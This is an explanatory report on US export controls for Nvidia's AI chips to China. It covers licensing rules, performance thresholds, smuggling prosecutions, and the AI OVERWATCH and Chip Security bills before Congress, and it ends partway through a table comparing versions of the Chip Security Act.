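# The Nvidia spy allegations of November 2026 and the push in Congress for tighter AI chip export controls

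## How the United States controlled AI chip exports to China before November 2026

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of chips used to train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The leading supplier is Nvidia, an American company. In November 2026 news organizations reported that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a relationship with a woman suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes the espionage claim. Lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that the news made Congress more likely to pass three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026). All three were already candidates for the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual US defense policy bill. Over the previous four years, the executive branch had tightened, loosened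 and rewritten the export rules largely on its own.

### Nvidia and the office that controls its exports

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, began in 1993 with graphics processors for personal computers. These chips perform many simple calculations at once, and AI models need the same kind of work on a far larger scale. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, about double that of a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data center products. Huang, a founder of the company, has long criticized US export controls, according to Fortune (2025).

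Three generations of Nvidia's data center chips matter for the export debate. The H100, the H200 and the H20, which was weakened for China, belong to the Hopper generation, and the B200 belongs to the next, Blackwell. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said on the *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that the company began production shipments of the third, Vera Rubin, in August 2026. The strongest Nvidia chip that a buyer in China had a realistic chance of getting legally that autumn was the H200, which was two generations behind Vera Rubin.

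The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of commercial technology. It writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply to goods with both civilian and military uses. Its main authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of a defense bill, the same route that supporters of the 2026 chip bills have chosen. The act allows BIS to issue a final rule without publishing a draft for comment. BIS used that power to issue the rule that governed sales to China in autumn 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

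In the Federal Register (2022), BIS justified its first broad controls on AI chips on security grounds. It said that advanced chips and supercomputers speed up data analysis, including with AI, and that China was using such systems to modernize its military. It also pointed to China's stated aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. In the Federal Register (2023), BIS added that China wanted the chips for AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. An online retailer and a weapons laboratory can use the same chip, so BIS sets its controls by the chip's power and destination, and examines the individual user when someone applies for a licence.

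### How a licence decision works

An export licence is the government's permission to send a controlled product to a given country or buyer. The seller first checks whether the chip is powerful enough to need one. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090 in the EAR's numbered list of controlled items. The seller then checks the destination. China is in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under US arms embargoes. The controls also cover buyers elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in one of those countries, so a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore also needs a licence.

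The seller then files an application through BIS's online system. BIS decides together with other agencies, including the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. How they review the application depends on the policy for the product. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to persuade officials not to refuse, while under case-by-case review officials weigh each application on its facts. Officials have discretion under both policies, but sellers are less likely to apply under a presumption of denial. BIS therefore expected about 100 more applications a year when it moved the H200 to case-by-case review in January 2026.

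The government can also act without publishing a rule, by telling a company that a particular product now needs a licence. In its quarterly filing of August 2026, Nvidia described several such notices, the first in August 2022. It also complained that licences can be temporary or carry burdensome conditions, and that business opportunities can disappear before officials decide.

### How the rules measure a chip

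The main yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP. It is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so a plain count of operations would depend on which format the seller quoted. The H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, but its TPP is about 15,800 in both cases. If a chip's formats give different TPPs, the highest one counts.

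| Chip | Operations per second (trillions) | Bit length | TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 threshold (2023) | Multiple of the 21,000 threshold (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 148 | 16 | about 2,368 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| H200 | about 989 | 16 | about 15,800 | 3.3 | 0.75 |
| B200 | about 4,500 | 8 | about 36,000 | 7.5 | 1.7 |

A chip at or above 4,800 needs a licence for export to China. Since January 2026, a chip below 21,000 can qualify for a more lenient review. The H200 lies between the two thresholds, so it needs a licence and has some chance of getting one. The B200 is above both, so it needs a licence and does not qualify for the more lenient review.

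The controls also use a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters. Without it, a buyer could combine many small chips, each under the TPP limit, into a system as powerful as one made of large chips. According to Export Compliance Daily, the stricter part of entry 3A090 under the 2023 thresholds covers chips with either a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 5.92. A lower band covers chips with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

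The H20 meets none of these tests, though it comes close on two. Its TPP is 32 points below 2,400. Its silicon measures about 814 square millimeters, which gives a density of about 2.9, just under 3.2. Nvidia designed the chip for China after BIS published the thresholds.

TPP measures a chip's calculating speed but leaves out its memory. When an AI model answers a question, the chip spends much of its time fetching stored numbers, so the speed of the link between chip and memory can matter as much as the speed of calculation. The H20 has about 15% of the H200's TPP, but its memory delivers about 4,000 gigabytes per second, more than 80% of the H200's 4,800. TPP alone therefore understates how useful the H20 is to a company that needs to run AI models more than train them.

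### The first rules and the chips Nvidia built around them

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the A100 and H100, then its strongest data center chips, to China or Russia. On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) followed with a general rule on advanced chips, supercomputers and some chipmaking equipment. Its chip control covered products that combined high processing power with a fast interconnect, the link through which chips exchange data. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which it could sell in China without a licence because their interconnects were slower. They kept most of the processing power of the originals.

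That lasted about a year, until BIS announced a revision on October 17, 2023. National Law Review explained that the revision dropped the interconnect test, kept the existing performance threshold and added one for density. BIS argued that chips below the old limits were still useful for training AI models, and Mondaq's legal summary links the change to potential military applications. The A800, the H800 and the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, now needed licences. BIS also extended the licence requirement to dozens more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, which made it harder to route chips to China through a third country. Nvidia then released the H20.

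Nvidia broke no rule by building to the published limits, and its Chinese customers did get weaker chips than its American ones. But each threshold that BIS published also gave Nvidia's engineers a target to design to. In September 2025, China's antitrust regulators issued a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them degraded products to comply with US law. They considered this a violation of the terms on which China had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment.

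The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for Nvidia's data center chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and write a replacement. In August 2026, Nvidia still described the scope and timing of that replacement as uncertain.

### The H20 restriction and its reversal

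On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. It did not depend on TPP, so the H20's design no longer kept it exempt. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the notice, out of total quarterly revenue of $44.1 billion. It could not ship another $2.5 billion worth, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments.

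Within months, the administration reversed course and began licensing sales to approved Chinese buyers. Fortune (2025) dates the first licences to July 2025, but Nvidia's later filings give August. In August, President Donald Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from these sales (Daily Sabah, *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*). Kress told investors that H20 revenue could reach $5 billion in the next quarter if geopolitical issues receded.

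In its annual report, Nvidia put its revenue under the 2025 licences at about $60 million. The Chinese government had restricted purchases of the licensed chip, and Nvidia could not sell the stock it had built up. From then on, sales needed the consent of both the US and Chinese governments.

### The H200 decision and the rule of January 2026

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that the United States would allow China to buy the H200 and the MI325X, a comparable chip from Nvidia's American competitor AMD. The government would receive a 25% fee in exchange, according to JD Supra. The decision followed a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The H200 has more than six times the TPP of the H20.

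Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the policy in a BIS press release, arguing that sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia similarly argues that if it cannot sell in China, its competitors will gain the customers and software developers there and use them to challenge it worldwide. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) quotes an opponent, the Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, accusing Trump of giving China the technology to win the AI race. The two sides disagree mainly about how dependent Chinese developers would remain on American chips once they had them, and how much China would benefit militarily or commercially in the meantime.

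The BIS rule that carried out the decision took effect on January 15, 2026. It moved exports of certain chips to buyers in China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second, according to AMD's published specifications, so BIS appears to have set the limits just above the stronger of the two chips Trump had named. The bandwidth limit also partly addresses the weakness of TPP that the H20 had exposed.

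BIS requires the applicant to certify that the exports will not delay any order from a customer in the United States or take up factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users. The Senate had pursued a similar aim in October 2025, when it passed the GAIN AI Act, a measure to give American buyers priority, as part of its version of that year's defense bill. BIS also limits total exports of a chip to China and Macau to 50% of the amount shipped for use in the United States, counting from the day the chip first went on sale to American customers. It compares the amounts in TPP, which for a single model is equivalent to counting chips. If American customers had received a million H200s since the launch, Nvidia could export up to 500,000.

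This cap would also set the export allowance at zero for any chip designed only for China, because such a chip would have no American sales. That may be the most useful part of the rule. BIS also limited the new policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when it published the rule. Together these provisions discourage Nvidia from designing chips for China that fall just under the 21,000 threshold, as it had done with the earlier thresholds.

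Other conditions concern the customer. Military users and weapons programs may not receive the chips or use them remotely. The buyer must have know-your-customer checks, and the applicant must describe the site's physical security and list any intended remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. A buyer that rents out computing power may not give an undisclosed user the weights of a model trained on the chips (the numbers that make up the model) without BIS's permission. BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant certifications, but much of the information about what happens inside a Chinese data center has to come from the buyer.

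Finally, an independent American laboratory must test every shipment in the United States before export. The laboratory may test a sample it chooses from each batch, and it must have no financial stake in any party to the sale. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips must enter the United States for testing before they are exported. Direct shipments from Taiwan do not qualify, because exports from abroad and re-exports still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

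The government also collects its 25% through this detour. The BIS rule contains no fee, but Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes a parallel measure in which the administration raised tariffs on chips defined by the same performance thresholds. Nvidia owes the tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government charges Nvidia on import. Nvidia said in August 2026 that it had been unable to pass any of the cost on to its customers.

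The rule treats Chinese companies more leniently at home than abroad. A company in Shanghai that wants H200s for a data center in China can get case-by-case review, but the presumption of denial still applies if it wants the same chips for a data center in Malaysia.

### What Nvidia could sell in autumn 2026, and what it shipped

Nvidia could sell gaming and workstation graphics chips below the thresholds to Chinese customers without a licence. It could sell the H20 and the H200 to buyers with government approval. Applications to export Blackwell and Vera Rubin data center chips still faced a presumption of denial. Chinese companies could also legally rent computing time on advanced chips in data centers abroad, because the export rules apply to the movement of the hardware. Nvidia's August filing listed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to restrict such rentals, among the measures Congress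 was still considering.

Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Nvidia dates the first of these licences to February 2026, while Roll Call dates it to May. In the quarter that ended on July 26, these shipments made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue, or less than $890 million. By then Nvidia had written off $0.4 billion on H200 inventory and commitments, and it said it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's market for data center computing. It blamed restrictions by the Chinese government, which AsiaOne reported wants to reduce the country's dependence on American technology.

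Sales then rose sharply, to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25. That was about 2% of Nvidia's total revenue, and roughly half of what the H20 had brought in during the few weeks of 2025 before the US restricted it. Kress announced the figure on November 17 and said, without giving a reason, that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to ship more. Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said the board recognized that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account.

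Reuters had reported earlier in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to approve their import to the mainland. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, in which licensed sales over the two quarters to October total less than $3.3 billion. This would be about $5,500 per chip, a small part of the price of an H200. If the count is right, most of the stock must have been missing from those sales figures. Reuters also reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months, which fits the accounts much better.

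### The smuggling cases of 2025

Besides licensed sales, chips reach China through diversion, which is the movement of legally sold chips to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have them. Deliberate diversion is called smuggling. Until the US Department of Justice brought indictments in 2025, Huang and Nvidia argued that AI chips were not being smuggled, The Straits Times reported.

In November 2025 federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people with a scheme to send Nvidia chips to China through third countries. They alleged the group had exported 400 A100s and tried to export 50 H200s and ten supercomputers containing H100s. On December 8 prosecutors in Texas announced a larger case against a network they said had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A company and its owner had already pleaded guilty. Trump announced the same day that he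 would allow H200 sales to China.

These amounts are small beside Nvidia's revenue, but they are a minimum because they include only what investigators found. Sales records do little to show how much investigators missed. Fortune reported that customers billed in Singapore accounted for $10.1 billion of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of 2025, 80% more than a year before. Nvidia said that the products almost always went elsewhere and that US-based customers accounted for 99% of the controlled data center revenue billed in Singapore, but this does not establish where the chips ended up.

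Roll Call reported that by September 2026 advanced chips had reached China through third countries, and that the Trump administration was trying to close those routes for the B200. Nvidia said that it had complied with export laws and that the Chinese military had not bought its chips.

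## The AI OVERWATCH Act: a congressional review of chip sales

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could license H200 sales to ten Chinese companies without asking Congress, because export law leaves such decisions to the executive branch. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require BIS to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before it approved a sale of advanced AI chips to China or another adversary. BIS would also have to refuse every application to sell those countries the strongest chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

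### Sponsors and versions

Representative Brian Mast, a Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bill on December 18, 2025, ten days after Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales. All six original cosponsors of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) were Republicans. Democrats joined later, and the legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists Gregory Meeks, the committee's ranking member (the senior member of the minority party), as a cosponsor. The committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026, with one member voting present.

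Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) on April 30 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. His main partner was Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the ranking Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. The two had urged the Commerce Department in March to suspend or reconsider Nvidia's licences for China, The Straits Times reported.

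Mast then rewrote his bill as an amendment to the House's defense bill, and in July Banks got another version into the Senate's defense bill. The versions differ most in how much power they would give Congress.

| Version | Ban on the strongest chips | Notice to Congress | How Congress could block a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, December 2025 | None, apart from a temporary halt to all licences | 30 days | Joint resolution, with a fast track |
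| Senate bill, April 2026 | No end date, but BIS could later change the thresholds | 30 days, or 60 in summer | No special procedure |
| Mast's amendment, June 2026 | Same as the Senate bill | 30 days, or 60 in summer | Joint resolution, without a fast track |
| Defense bill, as reported in December 2026 | At least 18 months | 30 days | Power to block within the 30 days |

### Which chips and countries the bill covers

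All versions name China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia as countries of concern. The original House bill also named Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. The 2026 texts dropped Venezuela and instead let the Secretary of State add other countries that are under US arms embargoes. Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies count as Chinese buyers, as they do under existing BIS rules.

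The review would apply to data center chips already covered by entry 3A090 of the control list, to similar products, and to any data center chip with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more. The bandwidth threshold would include the H20, whose total processing performance (TPP) is just too low to meet the other thresholds. The bill does not cover gaming chips, although BIS could still control them under its own rules.

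The Senate bill and Mast's amendment would ban exports of any chip that meets either of two tests. The first covers chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 21. The second covers chips that first went on sale after January 1, 2026, with much lower thresholds, including a TPP of 4,800 at any performance density.

| Chip | TPP | Treatment |
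|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 2,368 | Review |
| H200 | about 15,800 | Review |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | Ban |
| A hypothetical chip first sold in 2027 | 5,000 | Ban |

The last row looks odd because the new chip would have less than a third of the H200's TPP. The purpose is presumably to stop Nvidia from designing another product for China just under a published limit, as it did with the A800 and the H20. But neither test for the ban considers memory, so a new chip that copied the H20's modest TPP, low density and fast memory would still go to review rather than be banned.

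### What BIS would have to send to Congress

Before approving a licence, BIS would send the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee copies of the application and the proposed licence. The file would show the number and type of chips, the final user and all licence conditions. BIS could not avoid this requirement by issuing a general licence for a whole class of sales.

The Senate bill and Mast's amendment also require four certifications, each with the analysis behind it:

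- The sale has enforceable safeguards to ensure that the user has not supported and will not support the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern, even indirectly. BIS must also certify that the government has no information to the contrary.
- The sale will not harm the US defense industrial base or leave American buyers short of chips or of parts such as high-bandwidth memory.
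- The sale will not reduce the American lead in technology and installed computing power over the buyer's country.
- The sale will not harm US national security.

If a country's laws oblige companies to assist its security services, as China's do, BIS would also have to explain how the licence conditions deal with that obligation. A separate technical assessment would estimate the sale's effect on American leadership in AI, and the Director of National Intelligence could add a dissenting assessment.

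Read literally, the first certification would be very hard to justify for a large Chinese technology company, but an official who wanted the sale could still sign it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's decisions from most of the court review that other agencies face, and the bill would place its new section in the same part of that act. A false or careless certification would therefore cause more political than legal trouble, mainly if someone in the Defense Department or an intelligence agency objected.

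By July the certifications seem to have become easier to give. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Senator Jim Banks's office, 2026) lists three subjects for them: American supply and factory capacity, compliance with existing controls on users and uses, and remote access by unauthorized parties. All three resemble conditions that BIS set in January for H200 sales, and the office described the new version as a way of writing the administration's H200 rule into law.

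### The model in arms-sales law

Mast took his original review procedure from the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. Under that law, the president notifies Congress of large proposed arms sales and then waits, usually for 30 days, or for 15 if the buyer is a NATO member or one of a few other close allies. During that time, both chambers can pass a joint resolution of disapproval to block the sale.

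At first Congress could stop an arms sale with a resolution that never went to the president. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that any act of Congress with legal force must go to the president for signature or veto. In 1986 Congress changed the arms sales procedure to require a joint resolution, which does go to the president. That year it passed one against a missile sale to Saudi Arabia, but President Ronald Reagan vetoed it and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in 2019, and those vetoes also stood. As of 2025, Congress had never blocked an arms sale through this procedure.

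Congress influences arms sales largely before it receives formal notice of them. By custom, the State Department first consults the leaders of the relevant committees informally, and it often waits if one of them objects. The chip bill would not create a similar consultation stage, though one could develop by custom.

In some respects the chip review would be stricter than the arms sales review it is modelled on. Arms sales need a notice only above certain dollar values, while a licence for ten H200s would need the same file as one for 10,000. A president can also skip the waiting period for arms sales by declaring an emergency, as Trump did in 2019, but the two bills and Mast's amendment have no such exception.

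Mast's June text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is also weaker than the arms-sales law because it omits the 1976 fast-track procedure. That procedure lets senators force a resolution out of committee after ten days and limits debate to ten hours, so a simple majority can pass it. Without it, 41 senators can block a vote by refusing to end debate, and the leaders of each chamber decide whether the resolution comes up at all.

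Congress can already pass a law against any export if it has the votes, so a clause that lets it pass a joint resolution with no special procedure adds little. Mast's amendment has such a clause and the Senate bill does not, but the practical difference is small, and both would give Congress information and a delay.

### One licence from application to approval

Suppose Mast's amendment is law and Nvidia wants to sell 20,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai. BIS first checks whether the chip falls under the ban. The H200's TPP is below 21,000, its performance density is about 19, and it went on sale before 2026, so it qualifies for review. BIS and the other agencies agree to the sale, and both committees receive the file on Monday, March 1, 2027.

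A member who opposes the sale introduces a joint resolution. The only details it may mention from the licence file are the quantity and type of chips and the final user. This limit is probably meant to protect Nvidia's business secrets. Passing the resolution takes a simple majority in each chamber, but supporters in the Senate first need 60 votes to end debate.

The resolution then goes to the president, who favours the sale. The Constitution gives a president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure. Congress has to complete the process, including any override, before March 31. If the resolution reaches the White House on March 17, the president can hold it until March 29 and then veto it, which leaves Congress one day to override it. If it arrives any later, the president can let the time run out. Both chambers therefore have about 16 days to pass the resolution.

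To override the veto, Congress needs two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If every member votes, that is 290 of 435 in the House and 67 of 100 in the Senate, so 146 representatives or 34 senators are enough to uphold the veto. If the override fails, BIS may issue the licence on March 31.

For files that arrive between July 10 and September 7, BIS would have to wait 60 days instead of 30, apparently to allow for Congress's August recess. The extension would not give opponents more time to block a sale, because a joint resolution would still have to become law within the first 30 days, when most members may be away from Washington.

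The number of licences would also be a problem. BIS expected its January rule to add about 100 applications a year, or roughly two a week. Congress might find the votes to fight one very large sale, but it could hardly review dozens of ordinary ones this way.

### The ban on Blackwell-class chips

The ban would constrain a president who favours sales much more than the review would. BIS would have to deny the application, and neither it nor the president could waive the rule. To allow sales of Blackwell chips to China, a president would need Congress to pass a new law, which means a majority in the House and normally 60 votes in the Senate. Opponents would only have to block that law, rather than assemble two-thirds of both chambers as they must under the review.

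The AI OVERWATCH Act would change little immediately, because BIS already applies a presumption of denial to Blackwell chips. But the administration can drop that presumption at any time, as it did for the H200.

The proposed length of the ban has changed during the negotiations. The Senate's April bill sets no end date, but it allows BIS to change the thresholds starting two years after the Commerce Department sends Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. To do so, BIS would have to consult the two committees, update the strategy and win a majority vote of an interagency committee. The administration would then effectively regain control of the ban, because the president appoints the heads of the agencies on the interagency committee.

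In July, Senate negotiators shortened the ban from two years to 18 months, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report that Banks's office republished. The two years may refer to the period before BIS could change the thresholds. In December, Hamza Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), based on a Bloomberg report, gave the ban's length as at least 18 months.

If the 18 months began in late December 2026, the ban would expire in June 2028, about seven months before the end of Trump's term. He could then approve Blackwell sales, subject to the review. Blackwell would be at least four years old by then but still more than twice as powerful as the H200 by TPP.

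The ban would not cover H200 sales, because its main threshold is the same as the one in BIS's January rule. Members who voted for the bill because they objected to the H200 decision would get a notice and a waiting period for that chip, and a temporary halt whose length the administration would largely control.

### Existing licences and the temporary halt

That halt comes from two clauses in both bills and in Mast's amendment. The first cancels every existing licence for covered chips to countries of concern on the day the bill becomes law. It would end the approvals of the ten Chinese companies allowed to buy H200s, although Nvidia had already stopped shipping to them by November 2026. The second requires BIS to deny all new applications until 14 days after the Commerce Department submits its strategy. The 2026 texts give BIS one business day to issue each denial.

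Congress would set no deadline for the strategy. An administration that wanted to resume sales could write it quickly, while one that opposed them could delay it for years. The required contents would take some work, however. The department would have to compare Chinese and American chip production and estimate what China could do in AI with only its own chips. It would also have to determine whether being able to buy American chips would slow China's development of its own. Nvidia's case for selling to China depends heavily on that last question.

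### Trusted American companies and remote access

The bill would loosen the rules for some American companies. A "trusted United States person" could send advanced chips to most countries without the usual licence if it or a subsidiary kept ownership and control of them. This would probably most benefit large cloud companies with data centers in places such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where Nvidia's strongest chips have needed licences since 2023. The exemption would not cover exports to China or other countries under US arms embargoes.

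BIS would write the detailed standards, within limits set in the bill. A trusted company would have to keep at least half of its computing power, measured in TPP, in the United States. Owners based in countries of concern could hold no more than 10% of the company in total. The company would also have to maintain adequate physical security and cybersecurity, complete annual audits or attestations, and give preference to chips from factories that support American manufacturing. The 2026 texts added know-your-customer checks, which require a seller to establish who the buyer is and how the buyer will use the product.

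Those checks matter because Chinese companies can rent advanced chips in data centers abroad, and neither the existing rules nor the April and June texts restrict such rentals. A trusted company would have to guard against unauthorized remote access, but BIS would decide whether an ordinary Chinese customer counted as unauthorized.

The July text requires a certification on remote access, but only for the less advanced chips that BIS wants to license. Faisal reported that the December version also targets Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers, with language backed by Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican. This provision could have a larger effect than the export ban because it would cover computing power that Chinese companies can already rent legally.

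### The case for the bill and the objections to it

The sponsors' main argument is military competition. When he introduced the bill, Banks said that advanced chips power an AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party and that the winner "will determine the future of global military superiority", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). He has consistently presented the bill as support for Trump's policy, which makes it easier for Republicans to vote for a limit on a Republican president. FDD Action, the advocacy partner of the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, also calls the American lead in chips critical to national security in *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). Its endorsement of the Senate version (FDD Action, 2026) also cites the faster exports to allies.

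Nvidia has lobbied against the bill. A former congressional staff member who dealt with Nvidia told Reuters that the company was considered the biggest opponent of both this bill and the Chip Security Act, The Straits Times reported. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that includes Nvidia, argues that the chip bills could undermine American competitiveness and complicate export control policy.

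The competitiveness argument is weak for the H200, because China's own government has held back purchases. It is stronger for Blackwell, because Beijing has never had to decide whether to turn away a chip that good. If Beijing chose to buy, Nvidia could lose a large market under the ban, and Chinese chipmakers could gain more time to win customers there.

The trade group has a better case on complexity. Two notices a week, each with four certifications and a technical assessment, would be a lot of work for BIS and for the committee staff who had to read them. Supporters can reply that Congress has reviewed arms sales for half a century, but the law on arms sales exempts small ones. Exempting small chip licences too would meet much of the objection without weakening the review of large ones.

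In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Todd Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman from Kansas, objected both to the AI OVERWATCH Act and to passing it as part of a defense bill. He wants a defense bill free of measures that would harm the American AI chip industry. However, Congress has passed export controls in a defense bill before, including the 2018 act that the AI OVERWATCH Act would amend.

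Fixed thresholds also carry a risk, since BIS has had to revise its chip limits repeatedly. Under the April text, BIS could not relax the ban for at least two years, even if Chinese factories were already producing chips as good as Blackwell. It could still tighten controls, because the bill leaves its other powers in place.

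## The Chip Security Act and the technology of locating chips

The Chip Security Act deals with chips that end up where the US government never approved them, while the AI OVERWATCH Act covers chips the government chooses to license. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether an exported AI chip has reached China or another country under a US arms embargo. One permitted method is to time a signal between the chip and a server at a known location, which gives the maximum distance between them.

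### Sponsors and the committee vote

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on May 8, 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) a week later with three other Republicans and four Democrats. One of the Democrats was Bill Foster of Illinois, a physicist who later discussed the technical questions with Nvidia. The sponsors were responding to reports that smugglers were moving controlled chips into China, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

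The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Two committee members had voted against the AI OVERWATCH Act in January. The Chip Security Act does not change which chips Nvidia may sell or to whom, so members can support it whatever they think of the H200 decision. It also fits the administration's stated policy. The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, as saying the bill advances Trump's AI Action Plan by implementing location verification.

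### What the bill would require

In June 2026 Huizenga offered a revised text as an amendment to the House's defense bill. The version the House published would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data center chips sent to any foreign country. The requirement would cover chips sent to allies too, because chips smuggled into China are often first sold legally in another country. It would also apply when an owner re-exports a chip or transfers it within a foreign country. Gaming chips and chips inside the United States would be exempt, and a company that only manufactures chips for others, as TSMC does for Nvidia, would have no duties.

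Commerce could accept several kinds of mechanism:

- Periodic audits or inventories at the site where the buyer is supposed to keep the chips.
- Periodic confirmation by an American company, or another company that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips. An American company would have to show that it controls their operation, repair and disposal.
- Location verification by signals between the chip and a trusted server.
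- Any other method that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

Commerce could also vary the mechanism by region and by company. It might accept written confirmation from Microsoft for a data center in Ireland but require location signals from a small cloud company in Malaysia. Under this text, Commerce could comply without requiring any chip to report its location, although press reports usually describe the bill as a tracking requirement.

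If the bill became law in late December 2026, Commerce would have to send Congress a report on the possible mechanisms by July 2027, then issue a proposed rule by September and a final rule by December. It would then study stronger mechanisms, with a first report by the end of 2028 and another in each of the next three years. Each study would cover a method's cost, its effect on the chip's performance and any new security flaws it might create, and would estimate what a smuggler would have to spend to defeat it on a large scale. Commerce could make a stronger mechanism compulsory within two years of finishing a study, which for the first study could mean the end of 2030.

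The final rule could require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still outside the countries of concern, or when there is evidence of tampering. Companies would first have a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. BIS could also keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and demand the information it needs for this from anyone who designs, sells, ships or guards the chips.

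Commerce could waive any of these requirements if it found that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security interests, and that its other powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips. It would have to notify Congress 30 days in advance and supply a quantitative analysis.

### How the text changed

The original bill was shorter and stricter. Most of the concessions appeared within ten weeks, in a redraft that the U.S. House dates to July 15, 2025.

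| | As introduced, May 2025 | Redraft, July 2025 | Defense bill amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Main requirement | Location verification for every covered chip | Location verification, which could include audits and company certifications | Any mechanism that reliably detects diversion |
| Reports of suspected diversion | Compulsory for licence holders | Compulsory for licence holders | Commerce may require them |
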